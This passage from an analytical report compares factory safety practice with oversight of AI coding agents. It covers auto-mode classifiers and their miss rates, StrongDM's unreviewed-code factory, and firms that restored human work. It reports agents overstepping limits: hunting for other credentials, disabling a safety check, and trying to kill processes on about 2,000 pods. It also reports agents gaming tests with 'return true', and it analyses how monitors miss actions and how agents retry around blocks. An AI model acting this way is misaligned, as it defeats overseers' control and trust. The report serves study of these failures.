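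A limit based on the cloud bill might not have stopped the accounting agent, which did all its damage in less than an hour. Amazon's cloud logs a call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). A budget limit can therefore take hours to act, while an alarm on the calls themselves can catch the problem much sooner.

The limit also has to cover everything the agent starts. A hundred agents with a limit of $500 each can spend $50,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. Background jobs can also go uncounted, so Churchill's firm monitors them separately by checking the files they leave on disk.

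Setting a step limit involves the same compromise as setting a motor load limit. If most successful runs take 200 steps but a few take 900, a limit of 300 will stop some good runs before they finish, while a limit of 1,000 will let a looping agent waste hundreds of steps. Counting repeated failures of the same step separately would help distinguish long runs from stuck ones.

No such limit would have prevented the police tip, because it required only one form, cost almost nothing and stayed well under any reasonable step limit.

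### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the work that an agent or a person can return to after a mistake. With frequent checkpoints, a firm can let an agent try things it would otherwise have to forbid.

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work. Suppose each checkpoint takes c minutes, a mistake that requires a return to one happens every M minutes on average, and the agent saves every t minutes. A mistake costs half an interval on average, so the share of time lost is roughly:

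c/t + t/(2M)

The share of time lost is smallest when t = √(2cM). If a checkpoint takes one minute and a serious mistake happens every eight hours, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 1 × 480), or about 31 minutes. The agent then loses about 6.5% of its time, half to saving and half to repeating work.

The calculation assumes that somebody notices the mistake immediately. If it goes unnoticed for three hours, about six checkpoints will contain it, so the firm also has to keep older checkpoints and work out which is the last one made before the mistake.

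Rollback also can't undo anything outside the saved copy. It can restore a program's files but can't recall an email, refund $50,000 in charges or withdraw a tip to the police. It can also cause damage. In Git, a widely used system for tracking versions of code, one common reset command discards changes made since the last saved version, so an agent that uses it to undo its own mistake may also erase a programmer's work.

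### How auto mode decides what to block

A classifier can stop an action before it does harm, which is useful when the action can't be undone. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces the usual requests for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users had been accepting 93% of those requests. People who approve requests that often may have stopped reading them.

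Anthropic designed it after its own agents had deleted shared versions of code, uploaded an engineer's access token and tried to change a live database. In other examples, agents got around obstacles. One agent's login failed, so it searched the computer for other credentials. Another tried to release software, failed a safety check and ran the command again with the check turned off. A machinist who tapes down a door switch to keep a lathe running is doing much the same thing.

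Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. It automatically allows reading, searching and anything the user has specifically permitted. It also allows changes to files inside the project, because version control lets people review and reverse them. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools, so the agent can't use its explanations to get something approved. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags.

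Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

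### Newer figures, and a much worse one

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. One approval request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode caught 89%.

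People also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Mackworth's clock-watchers got worse in a similar way.

Adding a person to auto mode would have made almost no difference. The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. But the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and engineers responsible for a live database might be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

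Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

Auto mode did much worse in another stress test, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test used 128 scenarios that varied how many objects a command affected and how risky the environment was. The agent took 253 actions, 142 of which went beyond its authority. Auto mode missed 115 of those 142 (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions (20%).

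The published figures imply that about 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode had allowed those actions automatically. Some of the risk therefore came from the rules about what to check, just as a gas detector misses a leak in a part of the platform it doesn't cover. But the classifier also missed 70% of the actions that it checked and should have caught.

The 17% and the 81% are compatible, because the scenarios in the stress test were much more ambiguous than Anthropic's cases. The stress test also used an older model and came before at least some of Anthropic's improvements. A firm shouldn't expect one miss rate to apply to every kind of work. The rate is probably low for an obviously destructive command and high when it's unclear how much the user meant to allow.

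Simpler rules can fail in the same way. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's AI assistant to copy private code to an account they controlled on GitHub, a site for storing code. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so nothing stopped the transfer. Auto mode now checks whether the particular destination is public, private or trusted.

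### Why most stops are false alarms

Even a fairly accurate monitor mostly stops harmless actions if harmful ones are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 80% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It stops 8 harmful actions, misses 2, and stops about 100 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its stops are justified.

With the same 10 harmful actions, auto mode's published rates would give these results:

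| Monitor | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 9 | 849 | 1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 8 | 40 | 17% |

The share of stops that are justified also depends on how common harmful actions are, which firms rarely know. In the first example, 45% of stops would be justified if one action in 100 were harmful, but fewer than 1% would be if it were one in 10,000.

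A count of stops therefore doesn't show that a monitor is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that auto mode was useful. But with false alarms on 0.4% of actions, about 10% of sessions with only 26 actions would include a block even if every action were harmless.

A monitor can be useful even if most of its stops are false alarms. If 7% of its stops are justified, there are about 12.5 needless stops for each useful one. The monitor is worth having if the harm prevented by an average useful stop would cost more than those 12.5 needless stops. If a needless stop takes ten minutes of someone's time and costs $20, that harm has to exceed $250. A monitor that prevents the deletion of a customer database easily meets that test, but one that only prevents badly named files doesn't.

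### Whether the agent should carry on after a block

If every stop had to wait for a person, false alarms would end most unattended runs early. If 1% of harmless actions set off a false alarm, an agent has a 37% chance of completing 100 of them without being stopped. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, the chance is 67% for 100 actions and about 2% for 1,000.

Auto mode therefore blocks the action and lets the agent continue. It sends the agent the reason for the block, with an instruction to find a safer way rather than get around it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control to a person. If the agent is running without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so auto mode ends the process instead.

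Letting an agent continue after a block makes false alarms less disruptive but gives the agent more chances to do something harmful. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and an agent tries three versions of the same action, the chance that at least one gets through is 43%, assuming the misses are independent. Stopping the agent after the first block would keep the chance at 17%. The real increase is probably smaller, because a classifier that recognises one version may well recognise the next, and many agents switch to something safe after a block. But Anthropic's October report shows that agents sometimes look for a way around the block instead.

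The limit of 20 blocks can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach the limit after about 5,000 actions on average. An agent working over a weekend might take that many actions and then stop with nobody there to restart it.

The response to a blocked action should probably depend on why it was blocked. If a command affects too many files, the agent could be asked for a narrower version, while an attempt to use someone else's credentials could end the run immediately. Auto mode does part of this. Its classifier is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, but the agent can still continue with something else after a block.

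### When stopping does harm

Stopping is safe only if the machine or agent is left in a safe condition. A spindle that stops turning while its tool is still in the metal may break the tool, so a controlled stop withdraws the tool first. A furnace that shuts down halfway through a batch may ruin all of it. The device that does the stopping can also injure people. For example, the carbon dioxide that puts out a fire can suffocate someone in a small, closed room.

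Software has the same problem. An agent that stops after taking money from one account but before adding it to another leaves the books wrong. Databases can prevent this by grouping the changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. That protection may not cover a job that involves several companies' systems, so the firm has to decide in advance where the agent can safely stop.

Anthropic describes an incident of its own in which the harmful action was a shutdown. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a shared computer system). It had also queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A rule that always allowed agents to stop things would have let these commands through.

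Too many stops can also lead people to remove the stopping device. Gusto adopted auto mode because engineers had grown tired of approving requests, which was pushing them towards skipping the checks altogether. Some ships' crews went further and bypassed their alarm circuits.

For many jobs, it is better to set the problem aside than to stop or to carry on regardless. An automated production line can push a bad part into a reject bin and move on to the next. In the same way, the accounting agent could have left the corrupted record unchanged, added it to a list for the morning and reconciled the rest of the ledger. It would still need a limit on how many records in a row it could set aside. After 20, for example, the fault would probably be in the agent or the database, and the agent should stop before going through thousands more.

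## Inspecting the output instead of watching the work

A production line can reject a bad part only if something has inspected it. Some firms rely almost entirely on inspection. They let the process run, check the output and ship whatever passes. The usual factory example is a Philips electric shaver plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands. The software company StrongDM has tried the same approach with code.

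### The razor plant in Drachten

*Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (Markoff, 2012), a New York Times article, describes the Philips plant in Drachten, where 128 robot arms guided by video cameras assembled shavers in three shifts a day, 365 days a year. One arm put three bends in each pair of connector wires and slipped them into tiny holes. The arms moved so fast that Philips kept them in glass cages to protect the people supervising them.

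Accounts differ on how many people worked at the Drachten plant. Many say nine, and some describe them as quality inspectors at the end of the line, though Tilley calls the nine production workers. Markoff, reporting from Drachten, found several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as at Philips's shaver plant in Zhuhai, China. Both numbers could be right if the nine were only the inspectors and the several dozen included technicians. Either way, the plant was highly automated but still had staff, like Xiaomi's in Changping.

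Philips also did some of its checking during assembly. *Robots Help Philips Shave Assembly Costs* (Sprovieri, 2012) describes nine lines, each with five to eight cells. Separate lines could assemble the shavers' three main components independently. In a typical cell, a hopper dropped loose parts onto a tray, which shook them apart. A camera then located and inspected the parts, and a robot picked up those lying the right way. AutomatykaOnline's *Future-proof assembly concept for high-end shavers*, which comes from the robots' supplier, describes a later expansion to 13 lines and more than 200 robots, with quality control built into the assembly.

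### What final inspection can find

Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors* puts Drachten's output at close to eight million shavers a year, or one every four seconds around the clock. If nine inspectors on each shift had checked them all, each would have had about 35 seconds per shaver. That is long enough to switch it on, listen to the motor and look for scratches, but probably not to open the housing. A badly bent wire might make contact during the inspection and work loose a year later. A firm can test for this only on a sample, because the test wears the shavers out.

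The quality of what a firm ships also depends on the process as well as the inspectors. If a share d of the units are defective, and inspectors catch a share c of those and reject no good ones, the defective share of what the firm ships is:

d(1 − c) / (1 − dc)

If 2% of units are defective and inspectors catch 90% of those, about 0.2% of shipped units are bad. For eight million shavers, that would be about 16,000. If the process deteriorates until 20% of units are defective, the same inspection leaves about 2.4% of shipped units bad, or 12 times as many.

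Inspecting the product also can't reveal damage elsewhere, such as the experiment an agent deleted to make room for its build. A factory line could leak oil into a drain all night and still make perfect shavers.

### StrongDM's rules

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can reach which of a company's systems. In July 2025 it set up a three-person AI team. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, wrote that the team's rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy dates the idea to an October 2024 update of Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Before then, agents' mistakes had piled up over long coding jobs until the program failed. With the update, further work began to improve the program.

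People still decide what the software should do, which situations it has to handle and what limits it must stay within. Agents turn this specification into code, then test and revise it until the results are good enough.

The team soon found that it needed tests, and then that tests were not enough. Agents took shortcuts such as "return true", which makes part of a program return "yes" every time. If that part is meant to check whether someone may open a file, a test that tries only people with permission will pass, even though the program lets everyone open the file.

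### Why StrongDM hid the scenarios

An agent that can see a test can cheat by changing the test to match its code, or by writing code that does nothing except pass the test. StrongDM responded by using held-out scenarios, which test the finished work and which the agent doing the work cannot see. Each scenario describes something a user would do from start to finish. For example, a new employee might ask for access to a spreadsheet, receive it, and lose it when they leave the company. McCarthy writes that the team "often" stores scenarios outside the codebase, so it may not hide all of them.

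The idea resembles testing a model on data kept out of its training. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares it to hiring an outside team to attack the product, which is expensive but works well.

Hidden scenarios gradually become less useful if the agents learn the results. Willison, who saw a demonstration, describes agents running the scenarios constantly while the software was being built. Suppose the software passes 80 of 100 scenarios, and the agents building it learn enough about the other 20 to patch each one narrowly. The score rises to 100%, but the software might still pass only about 80% of new scenarios. A firm can guard against this by reserving a second set of scenarios for a single check before release, though McCarthy doesn't mention one.

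### How StrongDM scores satisfaction

Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents, so the same request can produce different results each time, and a single pass or fail means little. The team instead runs the software through all the scenarios and measures "satisfaction", an estimate of the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. A language model often has to judge this.

If the team ran 200 scenarios ten times each and the judge approved 1,900 of the 2,000 runs, satisfaction would be 95%. That could mean every scenario fails occasionally, or that 190 always work and ten never do. The percentage also gives a clumsy message the same weight as a former employee who can still log in. For access software, a firm would want to report unauthorized access separately.

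The judge makes mistakes too. If s is the true share of satisfactory runs, g the share of good runs that the judge rejects, and f the share of bad runs that it approves, then:

measured satisfaction = s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f

Suppose the judge rejects 5% of good runs and approves 30% of bad ones. Software that satisfies users 80% of the time then scores 82%, and software that satisfies them 95% of the time scores about 92%. The 15-point improvement looks like about 10 points, and the weaker software looks slightly better than it is. People can correct for this by judging a few hundred runs themselves to estimate the judge's two error rates.

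But f may not stay at 30%. If agents keep revising the software to raise its score, they will tend to keep whatever the judge wrongly approves. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* connects this to the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. According to the article, "return true" is a crude version of the problem, and subtler ones are likely to be harder to catch.

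### Simulated copies of Slack and Okta

StrongDM's software must work with other companies' services, including Okta (which handles logins), Jira (which tracks tasks), Slack and several Google products. Running thousands of tests an hour on the real services would exceed their request limits and look like abuse, and some failures would be dangerous to cause on purpose. The team therefore built copies of these services, which it calls digital twins.

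Agents also wrote the code for the copies. As Willison understood it, the team gave them the public documentation for a service's API (the set of requests that other programs can send to it) and had them write a program that responds the same way. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, later said the team aimed for full compatibility with the most popular client libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to communicate with the real service. In the copy of Slack, Willison saw a stream of simulated new employees introducing themselves before asking for access to other systems.

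StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences. This is a strong check because StrongDM's agents didn't make the live service. But the team can miss differences in behavior it doesn't compare, and Slack may change the following week. Agents may also misread the documentation in the same way when they write the copy and the product. The two would then work together, and the product would fail only when a customer connected it to the real service. Client libraries partly protect against this because other people wrote them.

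### What it cost and what came of it

McCarthy says a team has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Willison put this at about $20,000 a month per engineer, or $60,000 for a team of three, and found the method much less interesting at that price.

That money would also pay someone to read a lot of code. One program the team released, a store for agents' conversation histories called CXDB, has about 32,200 lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person could read it in about 107 hours, or less than three weeks of full-time work. But agents can rewrite a program faster than a person can read it, so somebody would have to keep reading.

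When Willison visited the team in October 2025, three months after it formed, it already had a working system for running its coding agents, copies of half a dozen services, and many simulated testers. It has since released that coding agent, Attractor, as three documents that describe the program in detail but contain no code. Users give the documents to their own agents, which write the program.

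These products show how much software three people can make this way, but not how often it fails. McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores, defect counts or record of customers' problems. *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) reports that the security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026, a month after McCarthy's account appeared. Delinea presented the deal as a way to combine the two companies' access controls, so the purchase is weak evidence about the factory. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* finds that only a few companies have written publicly about going this far, so few other accounts could supply the missing information.

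### The case against reading code

Dexter Horthy, who founded the software company HumanLayer, opposes dark software factories. In a talk transcribed by Conffab, he said their supporters believe the models are good enough, people are the bottleneck and firms should spend more on tokens.

A better argument for inspecting the output is that people can't read everything agents produce, and they read badly when they have to approve too much, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Even Osmani, who wants people to review the riskiest code, thinks it unrealistic for them to read all of it (*Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, 2026). A machine can run thousands of scenarios an hour and find combinations of events that no reader would have imagined.

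This is a good argument for using scenarios, but a weaker one against reading the code. Someone who saw "return true" in a permission check would recognise the problem in seconds, whereas scenarios would reveal it only if one of them tested a user without permission. A firm can reasonably do both for code that decides who gets access.

### Who is answerable

The Stanford article mainly objects that nobody may be clearly responsible when unread code fails. The engineers designed the system, an AI company supplied the model, and a third party may have sold the product. A buyer who asks how the firm made the software could get a truthful answer and still have no way to judge it, because no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. Contracts also haven't changed, so the clauses that limited a vendor's liability when engineers reviewed every line now cover code that nobody has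 read.

Philips is responsible for its shavers even though nobody watches each one being assembled, and a software company could likewise be responsible for what it sells. Pricing the risk is harder. The article suggests warranties tied to satisfaction scores or to the accuracy of the simulated services, but reports that nobody has offered one, partly because insurers have no category for such software.

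Another objection in the article is that the tests may not be independent, since the same kind of technology writes the code and judges it. A test written by a person is useful because that person brings different assumptions from the programmer. As with the copies of one reviewer, shared blind spots would let some mistakes past every judge. But the article's claim that no human wrote the tests is too strong. People on StrongDM's team curate the scenarios, and a scenario that a person wrote from a customer's complaint is fairly independent of the model. StrongDM also publishes which models it uses and in what role, so it could use one company's model to write the code and another's to judge it.

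### Software that goes back down the line

Unlike a finished shaver, software keeps getting new features, so its internal design matters even when users can't see it. A summary of Horthy's views by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, gives the example of a repair that fixes a bug but ties two parts of a program together. The repair passes every test, but months later someone changes one part and the other breaks.

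Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, calls the gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands "comprehension debt". Osmani ran into it after Claude added a favourites feature to an app. The tests passed, the feature seemed to work in the browser, and Osmani merged it. A few days later, Osmani wanted to change what happened when a user tapped the icon, but could not explain how the feature worked and had to go through it again step by step.

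HumanLayer had a worse version of the same problem. For about four months from July 2025, it let agents write code that nobody read. Then it hit a fault that the agents couldn't fix, and Horthy had to track it down by hand in a codebase he no longer knew. HumanLayer went back to reviewing code. In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, he said he had once advised people to read only the plans but had come to doubt that models can write good code unattended.

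This is some of the most direct public evidence on unread code, but it isn't strong. It comes from one company, with no defect count and no comparison with similar code that people had read. Horthy also sells tools for teams that keep people involved. Most importantly, the four months ended around November 2025, when, according to Willison, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI made coding agents much more reliable. A 2026 factory might do better, or it might take longer to reach the same point. StrongDM's account doesn't show which, because it appeared less than seven months after the team started.

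A better study would take similar changes to the same program, assign them at random to human review or to automatic checks alone, and count the faults over the following year. It would also record how long each repair took, because code that no one has read might be much harder to fix even if it fails no more often.

### When checking the output is enough

Output inspection works best when a firm can write down exactly what it wants. At Drachten, a part either fits in its hole or doesn't. Osmani describes a software job that is almost as clear. Every night, an agent run by Horthy's team fixes one kind of bad coding habit and proposes a single change short enough to read in the morning. Small jobs also suit agents. Horthy's rule of thumb is that they do well for three to ten steps and start to lose track of the task after about 20.

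A specification also has to include what must stay the same. Osmani imagines asking an agent to add GitHub to an app's login options. The screen has room for only three, so the agent drops the existing option that customers wanted. A test for the GitHub button would not catch the removal.

The inspector needs a source of truth that the producer didn't make, such as the live version of Slack, a customer's complaint or a new set of scenarios. A separately trained judge such as Scout may also help, but it still needs labels that people have checked.

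Mistakes must also be easy to undo. Philips can throw away a bad shaver, and a programmer can usually reverse a bad change. Osmani describes how the software company Vercel sorts its agents' runs into "success", "flawed", "blocked" and "manual", and ships only the successes. But if a faulty release exposes a customer's files, withdrawing it doesn't make them private again, so Osmani would keep people reading the code for logins, billing and connections that other companies depend on. StrongDM's product handles logins, and Willison called security software the last thing one would expect a team to build from unreviewed code. The simulated services let StrongDM's agents make mistakes safely before release, but offer no protection afterwards.

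Finally, the firm needs evidence that the inspection works, and running many checks isn't enough. In a small factory that Osmani built as a demonstration, one feature passed in seven minutes without a rejection. Another took 56 minutes, including two rejections and a wait for a human decision. Some of the checks found real problems, and others only added time.

One way to tell them apart is to plant faults, as Wu did by sabotaging the assistant. Programmers can automate this with mutation testing, in which a program makes small damaging changes to the code and records whether the tests fail. The results also give a rough estimate of how many faults the inspection misses. If the checks catch 45 of 50 planted faults, they catch about 90%. If they have also found 90 real faults, there were probably about 100, and about ten remain.

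The estimate is too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones, so it is better to plant faults that agents have actually produced than invented ones. StrongDM could start by planting a permission check that approves everybody.

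## When firms brought people back

Toyota, Boeing and the payments company Klarna have put people back into work they had automated, as HumanLayer did. They had different reasons and gave people different jobs.

### Toyota's sealed assembly stations at Tahara

Toyota automated final assembly because it was short of workers. Final assembly is when a painted car body gets its engine, seats, dashboard and other parts, and in most plants people still do most of it. During Japan's boom in the late 1980s, young people could earn good wages elsewhere. According to Koichi Shimizu, who has studied Toyota's factories, a quarter of the company's newly hired young workers left during their first year in 1990. In some work groups, temporary staff held three-quarters of the jobs.

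Toyota's response included a heavily automated assembly plant at Tahara. *Robots are not able to improve processes*, published by KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, describes how Toyota automated every assembly station that handled heavy components and sealed those stations off for health and safety. The plant needed far fewer production workers but many technicians to keep the equipment running.

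Workers' suggestions for improvements then fell sharply. According to KAN, this was because very few workers still did the automated jobs or even saw them. Someone who fits a part by hand hundreds of times a day may notice that a bracket is in the wrong place, but someone outside a sealed station probably won't.

Jürgens reports in *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers* that Toyota judged the automation at Tahara a failure and dismantled it. Fujimoto (1996) writes in *An Evolutionary Process of Toyota's Final Assembly Operations* that the plant was known as "human friendly but over-equipped", which suggests that it spared workers heavy lifting but cost too much.

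The lost suggestions were probably only one reason for the change. By the early 1990s the boom had ended, Toyota was making fewer cars in Japan and the yen had risen, so expensive equipment was harder to justify. Shimizu adds that Toyota found automation too rigid for assembly work. KAN gives no figures for the fall in suggestions, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it cost.

### The Kyushu plant

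Toyota's next Japanese assembly plant opened in 1992 at Miyata, on the island of Kyushu. Toyota's *Building Plants in Kyushu, Hokkaido, and Tohoku* describes a main line split into 11 segments, each with a group of about 20 people who check their own work before passing it on. Toyota no longer treated the share of automated work as a goal. The plant still had automation, but Toyota chose machines that reduced physical strain.

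Toyota also allowed a buffer between segments, which Shimizu puts at about five minutes of work. Its engineers had considered any such stock waste. With the buffer, a group could stop its segment to examine a problem or hold a short meeting while the others kept working.

Suppose each of the 11 segments stops for 2% of the time. Without buffers, the line runs only when all 11 segments do, or about 80% of the time (0.98^11). If the buffers absorbed every stop, the line would run about 98% of the time. Five-minute buffers cover only short stops, so the real figure would be between the two. With buffers, stopping a segment to look for a cause loses much less production, and Shimizu reports that workers felt less stress about doing it.

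Toyota says the new line had nearly 80% fewer defects than its conventional long lines and was 10% more productive. These figures are Toyota's own and don't compare the new line with the automated one at Tahara. They show that a line built around people could work well. But Toyota had changed the layout, the equipment and the organisation of the groups all at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using less automation.

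Cost was also a reason to keep the simpler design. Toyota rebuilt a line at its Motomachi plant in the same style for 40% less than heavy automation would have cost, according to a manager quoted in WardsAuto's *Motomachi marvel*.

Toyota rebuilt another assembly line at Tahara in 1995, and this time the supervisors and engineers who ran it did the planning. They wanted to build two SUV models on one line, but one took 258 minutes to assemble and the other 356. After comparing the parts, they sent the designers more than 200 suggestions, and the designers accepted about 150. The longer time fell to 254 minutes, close to the other model's 259. Shimizu considered the case unique even within Toyota, so it is better evidence of what people who know a job can contribute than of what they usually contribute.

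### Lost learning

Lost learning occurs when a process stops improving because nobody who understands it is close enough to see what could be better. Every machine may still run at its planned speed and every part may pass inspection, so alarms, which compare the process with a fixed standard, do not detect the problem.

Suppose automation makes a line more productive by a share a at once, after which the line never improves, while a staffed line improves by a share g every year. The staffed line catches up after this many years:

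ln(1 + a) / ln(1 + g)

If automation brings a one-time gain of 20% and the staffed line improves by 3% a year, which was one Toyota plant's target for 1996, the staffed line catches up after about six years and is 12% ahead after ten. The automated line could have met its daily target throughout, so its managers would learn that it had fallen behind only by comparing it with another line.

A process can probably improve without anyone on the floor, as long as somebody knows it well and has the time and authority to change it. The Japanese machining systems Jaikumar studied ran untended and kept getting better because their engineers stayed with them. Tahara also had plenty of technicians, but their job was to keep complicated equipment available.

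The number of suggestions is also a poor measure of learning. Shimizu reports that production workers contribute only about 10% of Toyota's improvements and supervisors and engineers the rest, though this is one manager's rough impression. On that estimate, losing all of the workers' suggestions would slow annual improvement from 3% to 2.7%, which seems too small a loss to justify dismantling a plant.

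But Toyota promotes its supervisors from among its workers, and making suggestions is part of how workers learn to solve problems. A plant could therefore automate a job, keep improving for years under supervisors who once did it by hand, and run into trouble only after those supervisors retire.

### Kawai's manual lines

Mitsuru Kawai, who started in a Toyota forging shop at 15 and eventually became head of manufacturing, had a similar worry. *Automotive manufacturing requires human innovation* (Bork, 2018) reports that Kawai had noticed about 15 years earlier that skilled workers' knowledge was disappearing because they had fewer chances to use it. From about 2011, Toyota set up around 100 workspaces across its Japanese factories where people did much of the work by hand, according to a Bloomberg article in the NZ Herald in April 2014.

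At Toyota's Honsha plant, workers twisted and hammered metal into crankshafts, a job that machines normally did. Toyota says what they learned helped it cut material waste from making crankshafts by about 10% and make the production line 96% shorter than it was three years earlier.

Manual work may not fully explain the shorter line. Gray's *Applying the Toyota Production System (TPS) to Automated Manufacturing Processes* says the plant was also simplifying its automation to adjust more easily to demand.

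The Land Cruiser's frame is a clearer example of how manual work can improve a machine. Robots welded the frame from several lengths of steel, but some welds were faulty and three employees had to redo them. Kawai shut down the robot line and had people do the welding. They found that the gaps between the pieces varied from about half a millimetre to a millimetre, and that the robots always used the settings for the widest gap. People welded quickly in a straight line where the gap was narrow and zigzagged where it was wide. This used 10% less welding wire and put less heat into the steel, so the frame didn't warp.

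The workers then programmed the robots to weld the same way, and the robots went back into use. One person now checks the welds, and Toyota moved the other two to different jobs.

Inspection at this plant had been working, since staff found the bad welds and repaired them. But the repairs let them tolerate the problem without learning its cause. Pierson of ABA-PGT had complained of the same habit, and at this plant it ended only with a deliberate shutdown.

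The evidence for the story is weak. Kawai told it to Bork, who also quotes Hans-Jürgen Classen, the consultant who wrote KAN's account. Neither account gives a defect rate. Toyota also had reason to stress craftsmanship publicly at the time. From 2009 it recalled more than 10 million vehicles over problems linked to unintended acceleration, and in 2014 it agreed to pay US$1.2 billion to end an American investigation.

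### Boeing's 777 fuselage

Starting in 2015, Boeing used robots on the front and rear fuselage sections of its 777 for about four years. The robots worked together from inside and outside the panels, drilling holes and installing about 50,000 fasteners that mechanics had previously fitted by hand. Boeing struggled to synchronize them. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* (2019) cites an earlier report that overtime surged and workers had to finish jobs after the aircraft left the factory.

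In mid-2019 Boeing began replacing the robots with "flex tracks". Mechanics attach flexible tracks to the outside of the fuselage, and computer-controlled drills run along them. Other mechanics inside the fuselage insert the fasteners by hand. Boeing's spokesman said this method was more reliable than the robots and needed less rework. He also said it needed less work by hand, even though it gave the fastening back to people, presumably because the robots had left them a great deal to correct.

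Boeing's *777 Quality Information* says quality and safety improved as well, but gives no defect counts. Boeing wrote the page to defend the aircraft's safety record, so it has an interest in presenting the change as a success. Before it chose the flex tracks, Boeing had also switched to easier fasteners in parts of the fuselage, which would have helped any method.

Boeing mostly swapped one kind of automation for another and returned one step to people. The drilling stayed automated, and the company didn't plan to change the total number of people working on the 777. Robots still assemble the middle of the fuselage and parts of the newer 777X's wings.

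### Klarna's customer service

The Swedish company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had lowered quality by putting too much weight on cost. Klarna began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a person.

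In 2024 Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with its AI assistant as with human staff. Either satisfaction fell afterwards or the satisfaction score missed something customers cared about, such as how the assistant handled unusual problems. Klarna did not say how much quality had fallen.

The firm also kept the assistant, so it was adding people to an automated service. But those people dealt with customers directly, which gives a company a chance to learn what customers find difficult.

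### The sign-off rule reported at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times then reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites both this report and Amazon's denial that any such requirement exists.

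The two sides also disagree about the cause. According to press accounts summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an early version of an internal Amazon document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was removed before managers were due to discuss it.

In its published reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

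Both accounts could be partly right. In the documents, Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shops, wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* says the temporary measures covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Amazon could have slowed all changes to those systems without a rule that applied only to AI. The documents are good evidence that Amazon planned extra checks, but it is still disputed whether a senior engineer had to approve AI-assisted work.

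The Stack reported that Amazon's cloud business had already introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems, after a smaller disruption in December 2025. The company denied that AI had caused the disruption. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening.

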